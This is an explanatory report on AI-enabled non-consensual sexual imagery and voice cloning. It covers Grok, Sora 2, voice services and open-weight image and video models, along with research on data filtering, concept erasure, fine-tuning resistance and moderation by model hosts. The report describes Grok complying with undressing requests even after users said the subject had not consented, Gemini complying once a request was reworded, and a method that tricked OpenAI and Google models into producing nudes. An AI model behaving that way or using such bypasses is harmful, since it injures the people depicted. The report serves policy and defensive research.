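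These steps had a measurable effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. X announced the second restriction at around that time, so the paywall or unannounced changes may explain part of the fall.

The restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images, including full nudity. A male reporter from The Verge tested Grok on photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothes in the app, on X and on the website, which didn't require an account.

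In a more systematic test by Reuters, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. Reuters found that it sometimes complied even when the user said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or very similar requests, so refusing them was evidently technically possible.

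The best evidence on what remained after the restrictions comes from Fontana and colleagues. They collected two million public conversations with Grok, 51,477 of which included an image Grok had generated. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely cases of sexualisation, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3 per cent of the conversations with images. This share can't be compared directly with the 53 per cent from December, because Bouchaud counted any picture of someone in minimal attire, whatever the user had asked for. The researchers left out 1,436 conversations whose images they could no longer retrieve, perhaps because X had deleted them. Even if all of these were abusive, the share would be below 6 per cent. Abuse on X had therefore become much rarer, though it continued throughout the five weeks.

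Three quarters of the confirmed conversations in the study combined two or more kinds of edit, and many of these edits looked innocuous on their own. A filter that judges each message separately will often miss such a sequence, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation and the images attached to it. Suspending the most active users might also have helped. Nine of the 839 users were responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 cases, and X had the logs to identify them.

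In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated in its stock-market filing that Grok's legal risks exceeded €460 million.

### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

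According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok within two weeks of the surge. Both restored access within weeks, after Grok's developer promised better safeguards. Authorities in India, France and several other countries opened inquiries or demanded changes.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the case open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and CSAM. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, a problem X fixed. Before finding that X broke the law, Ofcom must issue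 a provisional notice and let the company reply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case concerns X as a social network, however, and according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, British law limits what Ofcom can do about a standalone chatbot.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* quotes an official as saying that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had filed and found that none assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of CSAM on the platform a "low risk item". She argues that the reports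 should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December 2026, when an EU ban on nudification tools, which the affair had helped prompt, took effect.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general argued that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", intended to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. The courts have not yet ruled, but the claim of prompt action is hard to reconcile with the warning of May 2025. According to internal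 documents cited by Vergnolle and first reported by the Washington Post, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

### Do other hosted image models refuse?

Grok's main competitors have done better, though their safeguards have sometimes failed. In late 2025, Wired's journalists got Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, according to Legal Service India. By July 2026, AI Forensics found that the two services blocked simple requests to undress women, while most of the leading open image editors it tested complied, according to AInauten.

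SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a small test, published by the Guardian on 1 October 2026, that used an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, though Grok then offered a "less explicit version" that might leave her in underwear. Both removed the hijab. Gemini refused at first but complied after the reporter reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't edit pictures, replied that it would not have made the change anyway. The companies apparently based their rules on how much of the body a picture exposes, which leaves out women for whom uncovered hair is a violation. A test this small can reveal such a gap but can't show how often a model fails.

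Later that month, security researchers reported a method that fairly consistently got recent OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Ars Technica also covered the research. The finding suggests that a model's refusal of a simple request is weak evidence about what a persistent user can obtain. It doesn't contradict AI Forensics' result, because generating a nude figure is a different task from undressing a person in a photograph, and a provider can impose separate checks on the latter.

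### Voice-cloning services

A content filter may miss abusive uses of a voice clone because the words themselves can be harmless. "I've had an accident and need money" is an ordinary sentence that becomes criminal only when an impostor says it in someone else's voice. Voice services therefore rely more heavily on checking that the person whose voice is being cloned has consented.

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published a test of voice-cloning services from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily at ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, because these companies only asked users to tick a box or otherwise declare that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI asked for more. Descript, for instance,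 had the speaker record a statement of consent. Four of the six companies required only a name or an email address to open an account.

The test covered only the making of the clone. A company with a weak consent check might still catch a fraudster later from its logs, though by then the victim may have paid. A recorded statement is a better safeguard than a checkbox because the software can compare its voice with the one in the sample, but this works only if the software can tell a live speaker from a recording.

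The fake Biden calls of January 2024 show how the later controls work in practice. A political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording, which the magician said had taken less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The calls went out two days before New Hampshire's primary. Pindrop, a company that analyses audio for fraud, traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible within days. This was faster than most investigations, but the calls had already reached voters. The US telecommunications regulator later fined the consultant $6 million.

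ElevenLabs then began to block clones of the leading candidates in that year's American and British elections. Such a list works for politicians, because a company can collect their voices in advance, but it can't include the relatives of everyone who might receive a fraudulent call. For its most realistic clones, the company also has the speaker read a text aloud and compares the voices. It chose not to require this check for the quick clones that Consumer Reports tested.

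### Likeness rules in Sora 2

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video model that also generates sound, in an invitation-only app that required users' consent to use their likenesses. A user who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a short clip of themselves turning their head and reading out numbers. This gave the model their face and voice, and made it harder to enrol someone else from an old clip. The user then chose who could use the likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see every video it appeared in, including other people's drafts, and could delete any of these videos or withdraw permission. At launch, OpenAI also blocked uploaded photographs of people and prompts for living public figures who had not enrolled.

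This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a service accepts any face until somebody complains. It also gives a victim powers that no classifier provides, such as deleting a video from the app, although copies that viewers have saved will remain.

The rules did not at first protect the dead, and users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI stopped these in October at the request of King's estate and let representatives of other recently deceased people opt out. The actor Bryan Cranston, who had not enrolled, also appeared in videos, and OpenAI strengthened its filters after he and the actors' union complained. In OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the system stopped 98.4 per cent of attempts to make sexual content with a real person's likeness. At that rate, 16,000 of every million such attempts would succeed.

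OpenAI could make each of these corrections within about three weeks of the launch because every copy of Sora 2 was on its own servers. xAI had the same control over Grok but left the problem alone for seven months after the first press report. It restricted the public account within two weeks of the surge, once governments had begun to block the service and open investigations, but kept the website and app more permissive than the account. Outsiders could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly, while only the company could see what users made on the website. A regulator that wants to know whether a hosted model is safe therefore needs the power to demand the company's logs or test the model directly.

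## What changes when weights are published, and which safeguards survive

A developer that has published a model's weights can't correct the model the way OpenAI corrected Sora 2. It can release a new version, but it can't make anyone replace the old one, and people who exploit a fault in the old version have the most reason to keep it. Deleting the files, as Microsoft did with VibeVoice's code, only stops people who can't find another copy.

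Faults in training data also persist in published models. LAION-5B, the dataset behind the early Stable Diffusion models, appeared in March 2022. A researcher reported in December 2023 that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use the models that Stability AI trained on the original data, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

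### Filters and licences

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked sexual pictures. The classifier was a separate program, so anyone who ran the model on their own computer could leave it out. A filter like this is still useful to people who want it, such as a company building a drawing app for children, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to make sexual pictures.

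Licences have a similar weakness. A developer can enforce its terms against a company that uses the model openly and has a reputation to lose, but it would have to identify an anonymous home user before it could sue. Kamachee and colleagues read the licences of ten popular open video model families and found that five prohibited NCII. Two sections of the licence for Stable Video Diffusion, another Stability AI model, address NCII, yet that model had the largest share of search hits in the sexual Reddit communities the researchers examined.

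DALL-E 2, OpenAI's hosted image generator, came out four months before Stable Diffusion and could also make realistic pictures. Researchers got some sexual content past its filters. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people on a large scale, whereas variants of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for it. OpenAI had also removed explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison still suggests that demand alone didn't determine which model people misused.

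People who download a model can easily discard any safeguard except those built into its weights. Fine-tuning can still put back what the developer left out. A developer can try to leave out nudity, but it can do much less about people's likenesses, which users add themselves.

### Counting the adapters

Many people have added likenesses to published models and shared the results. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model that uploaders to Civitai had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that nearly all such models were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. Between November 2022 and December 2024, uploaders published 34,439 of these models, and users downloaded them 14,908,183 times, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Four fifths were tagged as LoRA adapters.

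Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,100 models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The models came from only 2,804 uploaders. Half of them had shared just one such model, while a single account had uploaded 975.

The finding that 96 per cent of deepfake models targeted women comes from a different sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two popular families of image model, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and excluded rarely downloaded ones. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people. Of these, 2,008 depicted women, going by the name. In the larger Civitai collection, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models also depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups.

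The count is weaker evidence of how many of these models people used for sexual pictures. About 14 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but well under one per cent had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, the usual label for sexual content). In the hand-labelled sample, 257 of the 2,083 had names that also indicated a sexual purpose. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise a sexual purpose. An adapter that only reproduces a face can also be used for sexual pictures if the base model can already produce nudity. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and they couldn't observe what people did with the files after downloading them. Someone may have downloaded dozens of adapters without using any, or made thousands of pictures with just one.

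The count probably understates supply, because it leaves out everything people made for themselves or shared privately. It also predates Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people.

The release of a better base model seems to have increased the supply of models depicting identifiable people. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs published Flux, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. In the hand-labelled sample, 29 per cent of Flux variants depicted identifiable people, compared with 7 per cent of Stable Diffusion variants. Flux made better pictures than earlier open models, and Hawkins and colleagues think its design also made it easier to adapt. The timing fits that explanation, but Civitai was growing throughout the period, which may account for some of the increase.

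### Which open video models people use for sexual content

Alibaba's Wan 2.x family dominated the Civitai search hits for open video models. To find out whether people used it unusually often for sexual content or simply used it a lot, Kamachee and colleagues took each of their ten model families' share of all sexual search hits and divided it by that family's share of all non-sexual hits. A ratio above 1 means that the family is more prominent in sexual content than in non-sexual content.

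They did this for posts in six Reddit communities, for models on Civitai and an archive of its content, and for videos on Civitai. They conclude that four families are used disproportionately for sexual content:

| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure |
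| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The conclusion is convincing only for Wan 2.x, whose ratio is above 1 on all three measures. Each of the other families exceeds 1 on one measure and falls below it on the rest. On Civitai, however, Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos and 91 per cent of the others, so its large share of sexual videos there mainly reflects its large share of all videos. Stable Video Diffusion and Wan together made up 86 per cent of the hits in the sexual Reddit communities, compared with 40 per cent in the others.

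The searches probably also picked up irrelevant material. The researchers looked for each model family under its usual names, including "Cosmos" and "mochi". In an AI art community, those terms presumably also return pictures of outer space and rice cakes, which would make the two families look less harmful than they are.

A more basic weakness is that the researchers used sexual content in general as a proxy for NCII. They had legal and ethical reasons not to search for NCII itself, which people tend to share privately anyway. But much sexual AI content depicts nobody real, and some image models specialise in cartoons. Kamachee and colleagues report no sign that any of the ten video families was used mainly for cartoons. The proxy could still mislead if people who make NCII prefer different models. For example, they need a model that keeps a real person's face recognisable, which hardly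 matters for videos of invented characters. The figures are reasonable evidence that Wan is a leading tool for sexual video, but weaker evidence of its share of NCII.

For comparison, the researchers applied the Reddit method to Grok Imagine, a hosted video generator that xAI deliberately allowed to make sexual content, and found a ratio of 0.58. They collected the data in November 2025, before the surge of abuse on X, so the figure is weak evidence of how safe the service was.

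### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The best evidence that a developer's choices affect misuse comes from three generations of one company's image models. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x, released from August 2022, on pictures from the web with little filtering. For version 2.0, released that November, it used software to score pictures for sexual content and removed those with high scores, and users complained. The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, gave no details about sexual content in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's output that the company had resumed including it.

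They then counted the variants of each generation on Civitai, separating those tagged as sexual from the rest. The numbers of other variants in this table follow from their counts and ratios:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures in training data | Largely unfiltered | Filtered | Not stated |
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Other variants | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |
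| Sexual variants per other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Version 1.x had about 200 times as many sexual variants as version 2.x, but this gap overstates the effect of filtering, because version 1.x also had about 80 times as many variants of every other kind. A model that few people build on will have few sexual variants whatever its training data. Comparing the number of sexual variants with the number of other variants of the same model removes this effect of popularity. Version 2.x had one sexual variant for every five others, compared with one for every two in version 1.x and about two for every three in SDXL. The filtered model's ratio was therefore about 40% of its predecessor's.

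The ratio may understate the effect of filtering, however, if filtering made the model unpopular. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content. If many users left for that reason and also stopped using it to make images of landscapes and cars, part of the 80-fold difference is also due to the filter. But others complained that the model was poor at imitating celebrities and artists, which has nothing to do with nudity. Stability AI had also changed the resolution and the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a request into numbers, and version 1.x remained available. The true effect therefore lies between a factor of 2.5 and a factor of 200, and these data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

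SDXL supports the case for filtering, because sexual use rose again when the company apparently stopped filtering. But SDXL was also a better model than either predecessor, and the researchers acknowledge that architecture and the community's preferences may have contributed to the rise.

Wan 2.x shows why regulators shouldn't rely on a developer's word that it has filtered its data. Alibaba's technical report says in one sentence that the company scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Wan still became the leading open model for sexual video. The company may have set the threshold too loosely, its software may have missed a lot, or users may have added the ability later through fine-tuning. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, but Alibaba published no threshold or error rate, and it didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues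 asked for details.

### Filtering the training data

A model trained without CSAM can still produce it by combining concepts from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. A developer could prevent this by removing all pictures of people from the training data, as OpenAI did with an experimental model in 2021, but few users want an image generator that can't draw people. It could instead remove sexual pictures, which requires a definition of "sexual" that software can apply, or remove pictures of children. Two non-profit groups, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend keeping children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have promised to follow their recommendations.

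*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests whether removing pictures of children from training data works. It first compares more than 20 automated methods of finding these pictures, which examine the picture, the caption or both. The best method found 94 per cent of the pictures that contained a child, but it also flagged 35 per cent of those that didn't, so about two thirds of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. In a dataset of two billion pictures, of which 7 per cent show children, missing 6 per cent of those would leave more than eight million in place.

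The researchers then trained image models from scratch, some on complete datasets and some on filtered ones. They couldn't lawfully or ethically try to produce CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute that also combines two concepts, children and glasses. Volunteers judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues treated security as a game between the developer and an attacker. The attacker may alter the model, then requests an image, and wins if it shows what they wanted. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The researchers reported the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95 per cent, which is 11 if one attempt in four succeeds. A filter that protected a hosted model well would make n very large. For an open-weight model, the time needed to alter it also matters, and the researchers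 argue that this should be comparable to the effort of training a new model.

The filter fell far short of both standards. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset took 12 attempts and the one trained on the larger dataset took nine. That is more than an unfiltered model takes, but still only a few minutes' work. The children in the pictures also looked about seven years older, presumably because the filtering software had missed teenagers more often than small children. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which took less than an hour. This brought the number of attempts to within one of the unfiltered models' figure and removed more than half of the age difference. In a smaller test with models adapted to particular children, filtering made no significant difference, as one would expect if the user's own photographs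 supply the missing concept.

A perfect filter on the training data would do better against requests alone, but in a simulation it did not stop someone who could alter the weights. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a cartoon character introduced after the model was trained, so no picture of it could have been in the data. None of the requests they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses, a combination absent from the original data and, as far as the researchers report, from the new pictures. When they gave the character a meaningless name, the result was similar, at 85 of 100.

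Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. Filtering also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, and the prompt "mother" produced older women. The models tested were fairly small, and the researchers warn that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, so the numbers may not carry over. They expect filtering to be even less effective with larger training sets, because more images of children would get through and the model would generalise better from them.

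This result and the experience with Stable Diffusion 2.x seem contradictory because the two studies measure different things. Creţu and colleagues asked what a determined person could do with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what a large community did. Most people who want a sexual picture rely on someone else to modify the model, and one modifier can serve thousands of people with a single adapter. Filtering therefore provides little protection once someone has made that adapter. Apparently few people did so for Stable Diffusion 2.x, since the unfiltered version 1.x was available and needed less work. A filter on an open-weight model is therefore best understood as making that model less attractive than its rivals, and how much abuse it prevents depends on which rivals exist.

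### Removing a concept from a finished model

Filtering the data requires training the model again, which is expensive. Concept removal, also called erasure or unlearning, instead adjusts the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early and widely used method, fine-tunes the model using a text description of the unwanted concept, without any pictures of it, until a request for the concept produces something else. Other methods edit the cross-attention layers, which connect words in the request to parts of the picture.

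Many of these methods cut the link between the word and the concept but leave much of the concept in the model. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026) found evidence of this in methods designed to withstand hostile requests. It examined the model's internal representations directly, bypassing the text, and the visual features of the supposedly erased concept were still there. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that an erased concept can reappear without any special effort, because some ordinary samples of the random noise from which generation starts still lead to the concept after standard methods have suppressed it from most others.

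Newer unlearning methods do better against users who can only make requests. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that resisted several attempts to recover nudity by changing the prompt's wording, its numerical representation or the sampling process. These attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are a good test for a hosted model, whose users can't change the weights, but they don't show whether the method withstands fine-tuning.

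Older erasure methods fail under fine-tuning. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used ESD to remove Vincent van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on imitations of his paintings. The style returned within 100 training steps (small adjustments of the weights), even for subjects that weren't in the new pictures, such as cats. According to the paper, the erased model was essentially no harder for an attacker to fine-tune than the original. Explicit content also returned quickly.

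### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Abdalla and colleagues wanted a model that would stay bad at generating an unwanted concept even if someone fine-tuned it to learn that concept. Methods for this are called immunisation or tamper resistance. An earlier one, IMMA, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning works poorly. In their tests, IMMA blocked the unwanted concept but also made the model worse at learning harmless ones. This matters because much of the reason for publishing weights is to let others adapt the model.

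GIFT, their own method, alternates between two tasks. In one, it trains the model normally on harmless pictures, so that the model keeps its general ability. In the other, it uses examples of the unwanted concept and minimises this quantity:

L = L_max + β × L_noise

Ordinary training reduces the error in the model's noise predictions. L_max is that error with a minus sign, so minimising it makes the predictions worse for the unwanted pictures. This alone would damage the output but might leave information in the model's inner layers that fine-tuning could use to rebuild the concept. A layer's output can't contain more information about the picture than the layer received, so the reliable way to remove information from the output is to remove it earlier. L_noise does this by pushing the values inside each layer towards random noise with the same average and spread. The number β sets the weight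 of L_noise.

GIFT starts each harmful-concept adjustment from weights it has just trained on harmless pictures, so the adjustment partly reflects what the model must preserve. Adding all the terms together would lose this coordination.

To test GIFT on sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues used some of a set of 40 pornographic pictures for the defence and the rest for a simulated attack, checking the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. The model protected by GIFT still produced noise or failed pictures when asked for sexual content, and it could still learn a harmless subject. ESD allowed the sexual content to return, while IMMA stopped it but made harmless pictures worse. Further training on harmless pictures made GIFT better at both blocking sexual content and learning harmless subjects, but the researchers haven't yet explained why.

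Kamachee and colleagues cite this result, one of the more encouraging in the field, as a sign that developers could do more to protect open models. But the test stopped at 2,500 steps, which is a small amount of computing. Creţu and colleagues ran a longer fine-tuning in well under an hour on one graphics processor. In the Van Gogh test, GIFT blocked the style completely for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures, though it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject. That limit is comforting for a painter but would be less so for someone whose photographs an abuser was using, if a near-copy of an existing fake were enough to harm them.

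Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT handles one concept at a time, needs representative examples of it, and may fail against more sophisticated adaptation methods. They tested it on an image model from 2022, so its performance on current video models is unknown.

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (late 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested four other methods, including IMMA, and found that protection weakened substantially, and sometimes vanished, when the real fine-tuning differed from what the defender had assumed. They didn't test GIFT, and their tests on image generators used painters' styles, so the finding doesn't refute Abdalla and colleagues' result on sexual content. But it means that a defender's own test, run under the conditions the defence was built for, is likely to overstate the protection.

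A paper from the same month, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), reports a newer method that held up even when the attacker could adjust every weight, at several training speeds and durations. But the experiment used a language model and only 100 harmful examples. Someone adapting an image model can easily collect more, and a defence that works for text may not work for images.

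These methods can make fine-tuning slower or less successful, but no published result yet shows that any of them can stop a competent person who keeps trying. The delay could still be worthwhile if it leads hobbyists to give up, but it lasts only until someone succeeds and shares the altered weights.

### Testing a model before publication

Sending requests and checking the answers is a reasonable way to test a hosted model, but not a model that users can alter. A useful test of an open-weight model has to remove any external filter and then measure what the model can do after fine-tuning, including types of fine-tuning that the developer didn't plan for when designing the model's defences. It should also check whether the model can combine a new likeness with sexual content. Testers can do this with the likenesses of consenting adults.

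CSAM is much harder to test for, because researchers can't lawfully produce it and harmless substitutes leave gaps. Testing whether a model can generate a child wearing glasses, for example, doesn't show how it handles bodies or pictures without a face. Creţu and colleagues also point out that deciding whether an attack has succeeded is partly a matter of judgement, as their volunteers didn't always agree on whether a picture showed a child. They suggest asking whether the output would be useful to an offender, which requires some knowledge of what offenders look for.

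The result should state how much effort it takes to make the model fail, such as the time, computing power and number of attempts, because almost any model will fail eventually. Developers then have to decide how much effort the safeguards should require. Creţu and colleagues argue against basing this on an ordinary user's patience, since offenders already work to hide their activities, may pool their resources and might wait several days. Likewise, the standard for nudification apps should reflect the operator's skill rather than the user's.

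Testers should compare the results with those for models that people can already download. They should repeat the comparison on harmless tasks, so that the developer can see how much its safeguards have reduced performance. It would also help to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that developers can first offer fine-tuning on their own servers and watch what customers try to do with it.

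Some language model developers have run such tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight language model in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, then measured the result. Kamachee and colleagues looked for anything similar in the technical reports of the ten video model families they studied. None of the reports described testing what a model could do after fine-tuning, and none mentioned concept removal, tamper resistance or a staged release. Only the report for Cosmos, Nvidia's model, described testing for sexual content in any detail. CogVideoX's developers, the only ones to answer the researchers' questions, said by email that they had filtered their data and tested for sexual content, but did not explain how. The researchers read only documents in English, and some of the companies are Chinese, so they may have missed something.

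## Controlling the sites that host and distribute models

A developer can't recall weights it has published, but the sites that distribute them can stop providing new copies. There are few such sites. Hawkins and colleagues found thousands of models of identifiable people by searching just two, Civitai and Hugging Face. People who upload such models often use pseudonyms, which makes them hard to sue or prosecute, but a host can delete a file without knowing who made it. The host is also easier to hold accountable because it is a company with an address, investors and a bank account.

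Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, but they also explain why models are hard to moderate. A moderator can't review a model's harmful output the way they would review a video, because the output doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. The same file may also serve harmless purposes.

The number of models also makes them hard to moderate. Hugging Face held about 300,000 in August 2023 and more than 2.9 million in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin for AI Forensics. One full-time moderator who spent a minute on each model would need about 25 years. A team of 25 could finish in a year, but a minute is only long enough to read the uploader's own description.

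### Storing a file and running a model

A host can store a model for visitors to download, run it for them on its own servers, or do both. On Hugging Face, visitors can run models in their browser through demonstrations called Spaces. Anyone can create one, and the site had 1.5 million of them in July 2026.

People who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the host deletes the file, but when a host shuts down a Space, its visitors keep only the pictures they have already made. Skilled users can still download the model and run it elsewhere, but many visitors use a Space because they lack the skill or hardware to do that.

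In 2022, a YouTuber uploaded to Hugging Face a language model that he had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Gorwa and Veale describe how, three days later, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to leave the file online if the YouTuber added warnings and disabled the model's demonstration. This would have kept the model available to researchers but not to casual visitors. The company had no content policy for such a case, and its staff eventually blocked the model altogether.

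This compromise might suit a model with real research uses, but not a nudification tool, since app operators could still download the file.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users that none of the staff were lawyers and that they had copied the terms of service from a standard template. The site showed sample pictures beside each model, which made it much easier to browse than Hugging Face. It later let users offer "bounties" for making a model of a particular person.

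In mid-2023 Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people but continued to allow models of them. A moderator would check new pictures from such a model before they appeared on the site, but apparently only if the uploader had declared that the model depicted a real person. Civitai also couldn't see what users made with the models on their own computers.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation in the United States and Europe. Civitai had already changed its rules several times under pressure from payment processors and from 404 Media's reporting. Because the new laws arrived at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed to the ban, but the threat to Civitai's income was evidently important.

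Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and other users copied the models during that time. They had begun organising on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. Gorwa and Veale had seen the same reaction on a smaller scale in 2023, when one user reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case the site removed them. Advance notice is fair to people with legitimate models, but it also gives other users time to save the banned ones.

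By July 2025, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them, and kept an index on a separate website. Some shared software that copied models from one site to the other in batches. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not expressly forbid models of real people. The company did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

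*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes dozens of models on Hugging Face whose file names showed that they were for sexual images of female celebrities. One produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been available for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models, and the company removed some but not all of them. It said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report more.

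A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face did not ban them. Most of the accounts still existed in June 2026, though the company had by then removed some or all of their files, including the model of the teenage-looking actress. Many similar tools remained. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that one user offered more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics. Tools on the site targeted members of Congress from both parties and a senior judge, among others.

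The re-uploads show that a ban by one host does not eliminate the files, but the ban may still have had some effect. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies on Hugging Face amounted to roughly a tenth. That was a minimum, since the archivists were still working. If they saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could satisfy much more than a tenth of the demand.

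But the copies were harder to find, and newcomers had to know that the index existed. The archive also did not replace Civitai's bounties or its large audience for new models. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of sexual deepfakes, at least for a time. Neither company has published figures for how many people gave up and how many moved elsewhere, which would be needed to check that prediction.

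Hugging Face could have caught many of the copies easily. Civitai identifies each model by a hash, a string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. Renaming the file doesn't change the hash, so a host with a list of the deleted models' hashes could block identical copies without judging what they depicted. Changing a single byte would defeat this check, but the check would probably have stopped people from copying unaltered models in batches. Hugging Face would have needed Civitai or the Zurich researchers to share the list.

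### GitHub's rule on purpose

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, encountered deepfake tools years before Civitai existed. In 2018 it apparently restricted a popular face-swap project to logged-in users, then lifted the restriction the following year. Some of the project's contributors worked through anonymous second accounts. Programmers on GitHub normally want credit for popular work, so Gorwa and Veale take the anonymity as a sign that the contributors knew how people would use the program.

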